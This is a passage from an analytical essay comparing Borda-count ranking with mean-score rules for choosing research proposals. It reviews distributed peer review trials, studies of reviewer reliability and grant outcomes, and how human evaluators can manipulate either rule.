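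Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed such a scheme after Merrifield received 113 proposals to assess in three weeks. Each applicant ranks m proposals from the same subfield, and anyone who misses the deadline for ranking them is disqualified. Each proposal appears on m lists and can earn up to m − 1 Borda points on each, so the scheme divides its total points by m(m − 1) to get a score between 0 and 1.

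Applicants have to predict how the astronomical community would rank the proposals, rather than give their own preferences. To reward careful work, the scheme compares each applicant's list with the order of the same m proposals in the combined ranking:

Q = 1 − (sum of the differences in rank) / (m²/2, rounded down)

A perfect match gives a Q of 1, and the exact reverse order gives 0. Merrifield and Saari suggest moving applicants with a Q above 0.6 up the final list and those with a Q below 0.3 down it, by up to ten places on a list of 100. These moves should affect only proposals near the cutoff, where Merrifield and Saari consider the order fairly arbitrary anyway.

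In their simulation, 100 applicants ranked any two proposals correctly unless the two were within ten places of each other. Having each applicant rank only two proposals was enough to identify the top ones reasonably well. With eight each, the error in the combined ranking was about as large as the uncertainty in a single applicant's judgement. They then made 10% of the applicants rank at random and another 5% reverse their lists. Q separated the three groups fairly well, and removing the applicants who had reversed their lists improved the combined ranking.

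These simulated applicants all agreed on what makes a good proposal, so a low Q did indicate poor or dishonest work. But a low Q can also mean that an evaluator noticed something the others missed. In the four-project case, evaluator 3 ranked the projects D, A, B, C, while the other two put D last. Merrifield and Saari suggest leaving an applicant's own list out of the combined ranking when calculating Q. Evaluator 3's Q is then 0.25, low enough for a penalty even if D is the best project. Merrifield and Saari recognise the danger of "conservative mediocrity" and propose telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative science, but this works only if applicants expect the others to follow the instruction. The US National Science Foundation's own trial of distributed review, which gave bonus points, raised similar concerns about a bias towards consensus.

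Observatories introduced distributed review gradually. The Gemini Observatory first ran a trial with Canadian applicants, described in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014). The applicants' ranking correlated somewhat with the regular committee's grades and agreed with the committee about the weakest proposals. Gemini then used distributed review for a programme limited to 10% of its observing time. The ALMA observatory in Chile tried it on 249 proposals before using it in a main call. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), that made ALMA the first observatory to allocate most of its time by distributed review.

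### A foundation that used trimmed means

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, chose scores instead of ranks when it tried distributed review in 2024 (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026, *Applicants as reviewers*). Each of 323 applicants and co-applicants scored four or five of the 140 interdisciplinary proposals on a nine-point scale, so each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest score for each proposal, averaged the rest and funded the top ten. A conventional panel assessed the same proposals separately.

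Differences in how harshly reviewers scored accounted for 20.0% of the variance in scores, and differences between proposals for only 8.9%. After trimming, which removed the most extreme scores for each proposal, the figures were 9.2% and 19.1%. Part of this improvement is automatic, because removing extreme scores makes the remaining ones agree better. But trimming also helped by generally excluding the scores of a few applicants who consistently gave far lower scores than everyone else.

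However, reviewers' disagreements about particular proposals caused more error than differences in harshness, and accounted for about 71% of the variance. Averaging ten reviews reduces both kinds of error by the same factor, so even removing all differences in harshness would have reduced the error variance of an untrimmed mean by only about a fifth.

Four or five scores per person were also too few to measure harshness well. On this scale, harshness had a variance of 0.66. A reviewer's average score also depends on which proposals that reviewer got and on the other disagreements, which together add a variance of about 0.60. Subtracting each reviewer's average would therefore have introduced almost as much error as it removed. It would also have hidden part of the real differences between proposals, so the resulting order would probably have been slightly worse.

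Wang and Shah report that John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 International Conference on Machine Learning, also tried adjusting scores for differences between reviewers and generally found that it did significant harm.

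## What have studies of real evaluators found?

Most studies of real evaluators measure reliability, or how closely evaluators agree about the same projects. A group choosing projects also needs validity, meaning that the projects its members prefer turn out to be valuable. High reliability doesn't guarantee good choices, because evaluators may agree because they share a prejudice as well as because they understand the field. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Social Science Space, 2025) reports that when applicants and a conventional panel judged the same proposals for the Volkswagen Foundation, their selections overlapped only partly. This is evidence about reliability, but it can't show which group chose better.

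The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between projects. It is roughly the correlation between two evaluators' scores for the same projects, so 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The same amount of disagreement produces a lower figure when only strong applications remain, because they differ less from each other. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies with figures between 0.00 and 0.50 for several reviewers combined, but some of those studies covered only a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%.

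### Ratings and ranks for the same applications

From 2014 to 2017, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research asked reviewers to rate applications and then rank them. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* (Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues, 2023) used the results to compare the two methods.

In phase 1, reviewers judged the applicants' records and leadership. In phase 2, new reviewers judged the research plans of the applicants who passed. Most applications had five reviewers. Each reviewer had a different batch, averaging about 13 applications in phase 1 and about 10 in phase 2.

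Reviewers gave letter grades on several criteria, and the agency converted these into points and ranked each reviewer's applications by total. The reviewers then broke any ties and moved applications up or down where they saw fit. The agency then applied a form of the Borda rule by converting the ranks into percentiles, because batches differed in size, and averaging each application's percentiles across its reviewers.

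| | Applications | Reliability of ratings | Reliability of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: the applicant | 3,156 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Phase 2: the research plan | 1,096 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

These figures are for a single reviewer. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k reviewers:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

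By this formula, five rankings were as reliable as about six ratings in phase 1 and nine in phase 2. Rankings did much better than the theory for equally accurate evaluators suggests, since that theory implies that ranking loses some information.

One likely reason is that ranks remove differences in how harshly reviewers score, which matter when reviewers see different batches. Another is that ranking gave reviewers a second look at the applications. In phase 1, 84% of reviewers had at least one tie to break, and ties affected about a third of their applications. Tamblyn and colleagues didn't test ranks that a computer had derived from the ratings alone, so we can't separate the benefit of using ranks from the benefit of the second look.

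Tamblyn and colleagues suspect that asking for ratings first made them underestimate the advantage of ranking. But it could have made them overestimate that advantage, because reviewers could see all their ratings when they ranked the applications. Ratings and ranks were strongly correlated, at 0.83 in phase 1 and 0.78 in phase 2, so the same applications would often have done well under both methods.

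The evidence on bias is weaker than the evidence on reliability. In phase 1, women received ratings 0.15 standard deviations lower than men with similar publication records. The gap in ranks was 0.09 standard deviations and not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 in men's favour to 0.04 in women's, so the bias in ranks could easily have been as large as the bias in ratings. In phase 2, researchers at the start of their careers did about 0.3 standard deviations worse under both methods.

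Ranking didn't remove the need for expert reviewers either. In phase 1, more experienced reviewers agreed more closely in their ratings, while experience made no clear difference to agreement in ranks. But in phase 2, panels with a larger share of highly expert reviewers agreed more closely in both ratings and ranks.

### Scoring first, then ranking the best

Evaluators can also give both scores and ranks, which the group can then combine. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023) did this in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, using the Mallows–binomial model to estimate a single quality for each project from both.

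Suppose ratings run from 0 for the best to M for the worst. Each project i has a quality pᵢ between 0 and 1, where lower is also better. The model treats a rating as the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability pᵢ:

Chance of rating x for project i = (number of ways to get x heads in M tosses) × pᵢ^x × (1 − pᵢ)^(M − x)

The average rating should therefore be about M × pᵢ. The rankings follow the Mallows model from the section on voting theory, so a ranking is less likely the more pairs of projects it orders differently from their qualities. A computer searches for the qualities and the level of agreement between evaluators that make the full set of ratings and rankings most probable. The model can also be fitted to rankings of only the top few projects.

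Gallo and colleagues illustrate it with 16 evaluators who rate three projects from 0 to 4:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven evaluators | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Seven evaluators | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Two evaluators | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Mean rating | 0.81 | 0.44 | 3.00 | |
| Quality in the combined model | 0.156 | just above 0.156 | 0.750 | 1, 2, 3 |

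Project 2 has the better mean rating because two evaluators strongly dislike project 1, but 14 of the 16 rank project 1 first. The model keeps the majority's order and sets the qualities as close to the ratings as that order allows. Both projects therefore get a quality close to the average of their mean ratings, with project 1 slightly ahead.

Seven evaluators in this example rate project 2 better but rank project 1 higher. Gallo and colleagues often see such contradictions in real reviews, possibly because people score a project against others of its kind but have to rank it against everything on the list.

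The researchers then applied the model to a real panel. In 2020, the American Institute of Biological Sciences had 12 reviewers score 28 biomedical proposals from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). After final scoring, the institute showed the reviewers the panel's average scores and asked each of them to rank their top six proposals. Ten reviewers submitted rankings, which together included only 11 proposals.

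About three proposals from a panel of this size usually get funding. The top three were the same with and without the rankings, so the model wouldn't have changed which ones were funded. It broke ties for seventh and eleventh place and moved one proposal from ninth to twelfth.

Adding the rankings had a larger effect on how certain the order looked. Based on the ratings alone, the leading proposal had a more than 99% probability of being first. With the rankings included, this fell to 58%, because many reviewers preferred one of the next two proposals. Those two had the same mean rating, and the reviewers who ranked them were evenly split, so the rankings couldn't break the tie.

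The model assumes that an evaluator's rating and ranking are independent given the projects' qualities, but an evaluator who overrates a project will probably also rank it too high. The reviewers had also seen everyone's average scores before they ranked anything. Both problems could make the combined results look more certain than they should. Since nobody measured what the proposals achieved, we can't tell from the study whether the new order was better.

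### Is ranking harder than scoring?

*Scoring vs. Ranking* (Cui, Kumar Pm and Gonçalves, 2019) reports an online experiment on how well people identify the best ideas by scoring and by ranking. With eight ideas, scoring was more likely than ranking to select the best ones, whether or not the people who ranked could declare ties. With three ideas, the two methods did about equally well.

Statistical theory suggests the opposite pattern, because ranks lose less information as the list gets longer. Cui and colleagues explain their result by the effort people make. Giving people more information about the ideas improved their rankings but not their scores, which the researchers think happened because the information led people to spend more time evaluating.

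A much smaller study also found that information helps people rank. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), 20 participants each ranked two sets of three computer-science papers, one set with checklists filled in by a language model and one without. They put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklists, hardly better than chance, and 22% with them. The study took the correct order from the conference that had reviewed the papers, so the checklists may have helped people agree with earlier reviewers rather than recognise better research.

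If ranking is quicker, a group can collect more judgements in the same time. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates that sorting ten short summaries of papers takes about an hour, while scoring one takes about 15 minutes. Scoring a paper eight times would therefore take as long as ranking it 20 times. In a simulation with equal reviewing time, sorting reached an accuracy of 0.81 near the acceptance cutoff, compared with 0.76 for scoring. When each paper had the same number of readers, scoring did slightly better, at 0.83, but took 5.8 hours per submission instead of 3.4. These results depend on how accurately people can sort summaries, which nobody has measured.

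Comparing projects can also change which qualities people care about. Krieger and Nanda (2021), in *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, studied 12 finalists in a drug company's competition for radical ideas. The audience, mostly scientists, watched the pitches in three sessions of four projects and scored each project on five qualities, including potential and feasibility. Of the 141 people who scored projects, 61 also divided an imaginary $100 among the four projects at the end of a session.

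People gave less money to projects with very uneven scores than to projects with the same average and no obvious weakness. The uneven projects tended to have high potential but low feasibility, so this worked against the radical ideas that the company wanted. The company had even told evaluators to give potential three times the weight of some other qualities.

Krieger and Nanda had no data on how the projects turned out, so the caution may have been justified. Dividing money also isn't the same as ranking, but their results suggest that people who compare projects directly may order them differently than their own scores imply. The Borda rule doesn't require direct comparison, because a computer can work out the ranks from people's scores, as in Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations. Experiments in which people rank projects themselves therefore test a different procedure from the simulated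 one.

### Rankings with a known answer

When there is a correct order, researchers can check how close a combined ranking comes to it. Lee, Steyvers and Miller (2014) did this in *A Cognitive Model for Aggregating People's Rankings*, using 23 sets of rankings by students at the University of California, Irvine. In one task, 26 students put the 44 US presidents in chronological order. Most of the other tasks involved ten items, such as cities to rank by population or films by release date, and some groups had at least 78 students. In four tasks, students made predictions, including the final order of the teams in the National Football League.

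The researchers combined the students' rankings in two ways, using the Borda count and using a model that also estimates each person's expertise. The model assumes that each item has a true position on a scale and that each person perceives it with a normally distributed error, whose typical size differs between people but not between items. Each person then ranks the items by their perceived positions. The model estimates smaller errors for people whose rankings fit a common pattern and gives them more influence on the result.

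The Borda count and the model both typically beat 80% to 90% of the individual students. The two gave similar results on most tasks. The model usually did slightly better, including on all four prediction tasks, though Lee and colleagues call the evidence "far from definitive".

The model also identified the more accurate students without knowing the right answers. The correlation between estimated expertise and actual accuracy was above 0.9 on many tasks, and the lowest was 0.47. This could help with finding out who the experts are, one of the main difficulties of weighting evaluators. But agreement with others shows expertise only if the well-informed people agree with each other and the rest make different mistakes. If most of a panel shared a misconception, the model would give the most influence to the people who held it.

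When students ranked European cities by population, or put the Ten Commandments in order, a sizeable share of individuals did better than the combined ranking. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, because if errors were independent, as in the model, combining dozens of rankings of ten items should produce nearly the right order.

These results show that the Borda count works well on real people's rankings. They don't show how it compares with the mean-score rule, because the students gave no scores. General knowledge is also easier to check than a project's future benefits. Finally, Lee and colleagues measured errors throughout the order, whereas a group choosing projects needs to rank those near the cutoff correctly.

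### Do highly rated projects achieve more?

The largest studies of validity use grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which averages reviewers' scores and converts the averages into percentiles. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that an early analysis of about 130,000 funded grants linked a score one standard deviation worse than average to 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

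Some of those grants had scores too poor to win funding today. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) therefore reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles. Within this group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variance in citations. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better percentile only 54% of the time. Grants in the best two percentiles did stand out, but 17% of grants with a perfect percentile of 0 produced no citations.

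Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and the agency could then choose among them by lottery or by its own priorities. But scores that poorly predict how one grant will do may still be useful for choosing thousands. In their data, grants received an average of 9.6 fewer citations for each percentile point worse they scored. At that rate, two groups of grants ten points apart would differ by about 96 citations per grant, while the median grant had about 128. The percentile explains so little of the variance because citations vary enormously between grants with the same score.

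Part of this average difference may reflect when the grants were awarded rather than the reviewers' judgement. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became harder to win. More recent grants therefore tend to have both better percentiles and more citations.

In a much smaller programme, mean scores predicted citations more clearly. Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, followed 227 successful applications out of 2,063 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. After adjustment for field and year, the projects with the best mean scores had an expected citation count about twice the average.

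Barnett and colleagues also asked whether disagreement between reviewers is a sign of risky projects with unusually large benefits. They found no link between citations and either the standard deviation or the range of a project's scores. This might seem to count against evaluator 3, who in the four-project case saw great value in a project that the others ranked last.

But the data contain hardly any projects like that one. When reviewers disagreed about a funded application, usually most of them liked it and at least one gave it a poor score. An application with only one enthusiastic reviewer had little chance of a competitive mean, so the funder rejected it and nobody learned what it could have achieved.

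### What funded projects can't reveal

The same problem prevents these studies from comparing the mean-score rule with the Borda rule. In the four-project case, the mean-score rule funds A and D, while the Borda rule funds A and B. A group that uses mean scores will eventually find out what A and D deliver, but it can't compare D with B, because B never started. Following more funded projects doesn't help, because they don't include the ones that only the Borda rule would have chosen.

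Studying only funded projects also makes scores look less informative than they are, because these projects have similar scores. If scores and results followed normal distributions, a score that explained 1% of the variance in results among the top-scoring fifth of applicants would explain about 4% among all applicants. That is still very little, so the narrow range of scores alone doesn't account for the weak NIH result.

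Tracking rejected applicants helps only in some cases. A researcher who misses out on a fellowship may still publish, but a project that needs special funding may never happen. If it gets funding elsewhere, its budget and plan may differ.

Citations also measure attention from other researchers, not a project's long-term benefit. A method that every laboratory uses may collect thousands of citations, while a trial that changes the treatment of a rare disease collects few. Barnett and colleagues note that scientists often say their most cited work isn't their best. A researcher's reputation may also raise both their scores and their citations, which would make reviewers look better at predicting success than they are.

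Citations are also extremely uneven. In Barnett and colleagues' sample, a third of the projects had none, while the most successful had 104 times the average for its field and year. A comparison of two rules would therefore need a very large number of projects, or the result could depend on a single one.

### A test with random grants

A field experiment in India avoided these problems by giving out money at random. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) studied 1,345 tailors, hairdressers, grocers and other owners of very small businesses in Amravati. They put the owners in groups of about five neighbours and asked each owner to rank everyone in the group, including themselves, by how much a $100 grant would increase their monthly profits. A third of the owners then received a grant by lottery.

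Because the lottery did not depend on the rankings, the researchers could compare owners with and without a grant at every ranking level. On average, a grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value. For owners whom their neighbours ranked in the top third, the estimates were between 24% and 30%. Giving the grants to those owners would have roughly tripled the total return. The rankings still helped predict returns after the researchers accounted for many personal and business characteristics.

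Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings. They found a minor coding error that didn't affect the conclusions, and the results held when they divided the owners into quarters instead of thirds. *Embedding peer interactions in business support programmes to generate information to improve targeting* (Awadey, Boudreau and Davies, 2026) reports early evidence from Ghana that what business owners learn about each other may also help direct grants and training.

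The Indian experiment is unusually strong evidence that people's rankings can predict real benefits, but the conditions were favourable. Owners ranked only about five people, whom they knew well and often visited, and their answers to this question didn't affect who received money. The rankings also compared owners only with their own group, so an owner ranked low in a strong group could be better than one ranked high in a weak group. Hussam and colleagues therefore also asked people to say which fifth of the wider community each owner belonged in.

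A funder could use a similar lottery to compare the mean-score and Borda rules. It could fund the projects selected under both rules, draw lots among those selected under only one, and later compare the results of the mean-score winners with those of the Borda winners. This would require enough projects on which the rules disagree and a good measure of long-term benefit.

### How realistic are the simulated evaluators?

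Real evaluators disagree about as much as the broad panels in Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. In the simulations, two evaluators' scores correlate at 0.2 to 0.3 when expertise is very broad (β = 5) and at about 0.5 when everyone has the same expertise. The Borda rule has a clear advantage over mean scores for the very broad panels.

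The disagreement may have a different cause from that in the simulations, where an evaluator makes no error on a project that exactly matches their expertise. The Norwegian funders all matched applications to reviewers' expertise, but agreement was still low. Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than others. This doesn't prove that specialists are less accurate, since they may have received the most complex applications or noticed problems on which experts reasonably differ. In the Canadian results for phase 2, by contrast, highly expert reviewers agreed more than others.

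Differences in reviewers' harshness, which the simulations leave out, mattered little in Norway, where adjusting every reviewer's scores to remove them would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. They mattered much more in the Volkswagen Foundation's trial, so a group can't assume that ranks will help much with these differences until it has looked at its own reviewers' scores.

The simulations' assumption that evaluators make independent errors looks doubtful. The students' combined rankings sometimes went wrong in ways that independent errors can't easily explain, and many real panels discuss proposals before they give final scores. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that discussion can increase agreement through deference or group pressure without making the judgements more accurate. If evaluators tend to share errors, adding more of them helps both rules less than the simulations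 suggest.

People can rank fairly long lists when they know the subject, as the students did with the 44 presidents. The Canadian reviewers ranked up to 20 applications, but they started from an order based on their own ratings. None of these studies had people rank 100 unfamiliar projects from scratch, and people in Cui and colleagues' experiment had trouble ranking even eight ideas. The simulations derive ranks from scores, so they don't test whether people can do this. They also leave out ties, which were common in the Canadian ratings.

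A randomised trial could test the central assumption that errors grow with distance from an evaluator's expertise. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025), registered in December 2025, is a plan to assign reviewers at random to proposals either close to or further from their own research. The reviewers predict each project's results, such as publications, citations and clinical collaborations, and Franzoni compares the predictions with what happened. The plan calls for at least 490 reviews and includes measuring how much averaging a group's predictions improves accuracy. The registration doesn't yet include results.

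Another trial changes the questions that reviewers answer. In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento et al. (2025) planned to have four people review each of 133 proposals, three with a standard form and one with a new form. The new form asks the reviewer to list a project's possible outcomes and give each one a value from 0 to 10 and a probability. The project's expected value is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. Comparing the two forms could show whether ordinary scores penalise risky projects, but the plan covers only scores and hypothetical funding decisions, not what the projects achieve. Neither trial compares ranks with mean scores.

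## Can evaluators manipulate the result?

In the simulations, evaluators report what they believe. Real evaluators may distort their reports to help a favourite project, perhaps their own or a colleague's. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) reviews studies of people who judge their own competitors. Employees competing for promotion gave their coworkers lower grades, and business owners favoured friends and family when money was at stake. Students in laboratory experiments marked down each other's work to win a prize.

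### One dishonest evaluator under each rule

Suppose three evaluators score four projects from 0 to 10, and there is money for one. These are their honest scores:

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean score | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.00 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.00 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.67 | 0 |

Both rules fund A, but evaluator 3 prefers B. Under the mean-score rule, evaluator 3 can exaggerate by giving B a 10 and every other project a 0. Under the Borda rule, evaluator 3 already ranks B first and can't raise it further, but can move A to last place by submitting the ranking B, C, D, A.

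| Project | Mean score after exaggeration | Borda points after burying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.67 | 6 |
| B | 7.67 | 7 |
| C | 3.00 | 4 |
| D | 1.67 | 1 |

B now wins under both rules.

Böttcher and Klingebiel recognise the danger for mean scores but think that ranking largely avoids it. In their view, evaluators give their favourite projects the best chance by ranking all projects in their true order of preference, which leaves "little room for gaming". The example contradicts this, because evaluator 3 gets B funded only by submitting a false order. According to *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010), Borda himself seems to have known of the weakness, and he reportedly told critics that he meant his method only for honest people.

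### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that under any rule that meets certain conditions, an evaluator can in some situation get a project they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The conditions are that the rule chooses one project from the evaluators' rankings without using chance, evaluators may hold any ranking, at least three projects can win, and no single evaluator always decides the result.

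The Borda rule meets these conditions whenever there are three or more projects. With only two, it is a majority vote, and an evaluator can do no better than vote honestly. In that case, Böttcher and Klingebiel's claim is correct, and the Borda rule has an advantage over the mean-score rule, under which evaluators can still gain by exaggerating.

The theorem concerns a single winner, but evaluators can also manipulate the result when the budget covers several projects. Suppose the group in the example can fund two projects and everyone ranks a fifth project, E, first. E is certain to win, the other four keep their points, and evaluator 3 can still keep A out of second place by burying A.

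Mean scores are no safer in principle. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem that covers scores as well as rankings. Neither theorem shows how often an evaluator can manipulate a rule or how much damage this does.

### How far can one evaluator move a project?

In this example, three evaluators assess 100 projects, and there is money for ten. The projects' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Two evaluators judge every project correctly and report honestly. The third knows the other two's rankings and wants the group to fund a mediocre favourite.

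Under the Borda rule, the third evaluator ranks the favourite first, for 99 points, and the tenth-best project last. If the favourite's true place is b, it gets 100 − b points from each honest evaluator, while the tenth-best project gets 90 from each. The favourite finishes ahead if:

2 × (100 − b) + 99 > 2 × 90

This holds for any project down to 59th place. The third evaluator also has to put the eleventh-best project and those just after it near the bottom, and there is enough room there for all of them. The same method can replace the whole portfolio:

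| Rule | Worst single project that one evaluator can get into the portfolio | Worst ten projects that one evaluator can put in place of the best ten |
|---|---|---|
| Borda rule | 59th | 41st to 50th |
| Mean-score rule, scores from 0 to 10 | 60th | 42nd to 51st |
| Mean-score rule, no limits on scores | 100th | 91st to 100th |

In the innovation simulation, which values projects on a scale from −5 to 5, a portfolio of the projects ranked 41st to 50th would be worth about 5, compared with 45 for the best ten, so manipulation could greatly reduce the value of the chosen portfolio.

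The last row partly supports the claim. If scores have no limits, one dishonest evaluator can dictate the entire portfolio, however large the panel. The Borda rule caps that influence, but a scale with fixed ends caps it by almost the same amount. A larger panel helps under both methods. With nine honest evaluators instead of two, the worst single project that a dishonest evaluator can get funded ranks 20th under the Borda rule and 21st on the fixed scale.

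The two caps are equally strong only if honest evaluators use the whole scale. If two honest evaluators give only scores from 5 to 8, the worst project gets at least 10 points from them and the best gets at most 16. A third evaluator who gives the worst project 10 and the best 0 then puts the worst ahead, by 20 to 16. Ranking prevents this because everyone has to use every place from first to last.

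### What a manipulator needs to know

Exaggerating scores takes no skill, because an evaluator who only wants to help one project can never hurt it by giving all its rivals the lowest score. Burying requires some knowledge of the competition, since burying the wrong project wastes the effort and may help a stronger rival.

In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) examined this difference for people who judge each other's work. In a small example with the Borda rule, they found no fixed way of reordering a ranking that helped a dishonest evaluator regardless of how good the evaluator's own work was.

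They then asked 55 students to try to manipulate a Borda count. Each student played one of 20 competitors and ranked four other entries, knowing the values of those entries and their own. In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which on average gained them nothing. By the fourth round, 96% ranked the entries by how far their values were from their own entry's, with the most distant first. For example, a student whose entry was worth 10 would rank entries worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12. Against honest competitors, this strategy improved a player's expected position wherever their own entry ranked.

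The students had instructions to cheat, feedback after each of the first four rounds and a hint after the second. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can learn to manipulate rankings, but not how many would choose to. Colleagues on a small panel may not need much practice, because they often know which projects the others like.

### When several evaluators manipulate

When an evaluator buries a rival in a ranking, other projects move up, a side effect that exaggerating scores doesn't have. Suppose half of the evaluators rank four projects A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone buries the main rival, the rankings become A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A. Every evaluator gives C 2 points, while A and B average 1.5, so the group funds a project that everyone considers third best. Under the mean-score rule, each side could give its favourite a 10 and the rival a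 0 while keeping C's score low. A and B would tie, and the group would still fund one of the two best projects.

Evaluators can also work together. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, used a model in which a share θ of a large group has the same ranking and everyone else ranks the projects at random. For each rule there is a threshold. If θ is below it, a coalition can almost always change the winner to one that all its members prefer. Above it, this is almost never possible. For n projects:

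Threshold for the Borda rule = (n − 2)/(n + 1)

To see where this comes from, consider a coalition that supports the second project in the shared ranking:

1. Evaluators with the shared ranking put the best project 1 point ahead of the second.
2. Half of the others prefer the second project. They rank it first and the best one last, which puts it n − 1 points ahead.
3. The remaining evaluators honestly prefer the best project, and put it (n + 1)/3 points ahead on average.

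The coalition wins if ½(1 − θ) × [(n − 1) − (n + 1)/3] is greater than θ, and solving for θ gives the threshold.

| Number of projects | Borda threshold | Plurality threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% |
| 10 | 73% | 29% |
| 100 | 97% | 33% |

Coalitions can therefore harm the Borda rule most on long lists, which are also where it does best with honest evaluators. In rankings based on Netflix users' film ratings, Durand also found that the Borda rule became more vulnerable to manipulation as the number of films grew. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, was open to manipulation in fewer than 12% of cases. These results concern single winners and groups of at least a thousand people.

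*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) covers score voting, which Durand didn't study. In its simulations, the Borda rule and score voting were both among the rules most vulnerable to strategic voting, and instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable. A group therefore has little reason to choose either Borda counts or mean scores as protection against manipulation.

### How much value does manipulation cost?

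A successful manipulation may do little harm if the new winner is nearly as good. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, simulated panels, mostly of ten voters, in which one member knew all the other rankings and voted to get the best result for themselves. One of their measures of loss was how much lower the winner stood, on average, in the voters' true rankings. The loss under the Borda rule was noticeable but far smaller than under rules that penalise last places heavily, and Borda usually still did fairly well.

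The Borda count resisted manipulation poorly with data from figure skating, where the judges largely agreed on the winner. With 30 competitors, a single dishonest judge could threaten the result until the panel had about 50 members. If every honest judge puts the best skater just one place ahead of the second-best, one judge who ranks the best skater last and the second-best first can outweigh 28 others. A long list of projects with several strong ones close together at the top would carry the same risk.

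Coalitions may also do less damage than their success rate suggests. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) studied manipulators with only partial information about other people's votes. Using data from an Irish election, they found that coalitions often had a high chance of changing a Borda result but never reduced the honest voters' total utility by more than 5%, according to Ianovski and colleagues' summary. A coalition succeeds most easily with an option that many others already like, which limits the damage, though less so on a panel of three.

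Strategic voting can even improve the result when people disagree because they stand to gain different amounts. Ianovski and colleagues describe simulations by Lehtinen in which voters had only rough information about each other. Voters with strong preferences were more likely to manipulate, so the Borda result reflected strength of preference, which honest rankings hide, and the option with the greatest total utility won more often. This doesn't carry over to experts estimating the same value, because the expert who most wants a project funded isn't necessarily the one who judges it best.

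In a laboratory experiment by Bassi, groups of five people chose among four options, and plurality produced higher total payoffs than the Borda rule or approval voting. None of this work measures how much value is lost to manipulation under the mean-score rule with a small panel, so there is no direct comparison with the loss under the Borda rule.

### Adding projects to the list

The Borda rule has a second weakness, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators compare projects A and B, and there is money for only one. The team behind B also submits C and D, two weaker versions of B.

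| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean score | Borda points, A and B only | Borda points, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.00 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.67 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | – | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.00 | – | 1 |

With only A and B on the list, A wins. Adding C and D makes B the winner, although nobody changes their mind about A or B and nobody ranks C or D above B. Evaluator 3 places C and D, the two weaker versions, between B and A, which increases B's lead on that list from 1 point to 3. The other two evaluators place them below both A and B, so A's lead stays at 1 point on each of their lists. If all three had put C and D at the bottom, A would still have won.

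Nauru, a Pacific island state, elects its parliament by a variant of the Borda count. The politician Roland Kun has described factions there putting up "buffer candidates" to push down their main competitors. An organiser who chooses which proposals to shortlist can influence the result in the same way, even by accident.

Voting theorists call immunity to such changes "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Mean scores have this property if evaluators score each project on an absolute scale, such as expected benefit in euros.

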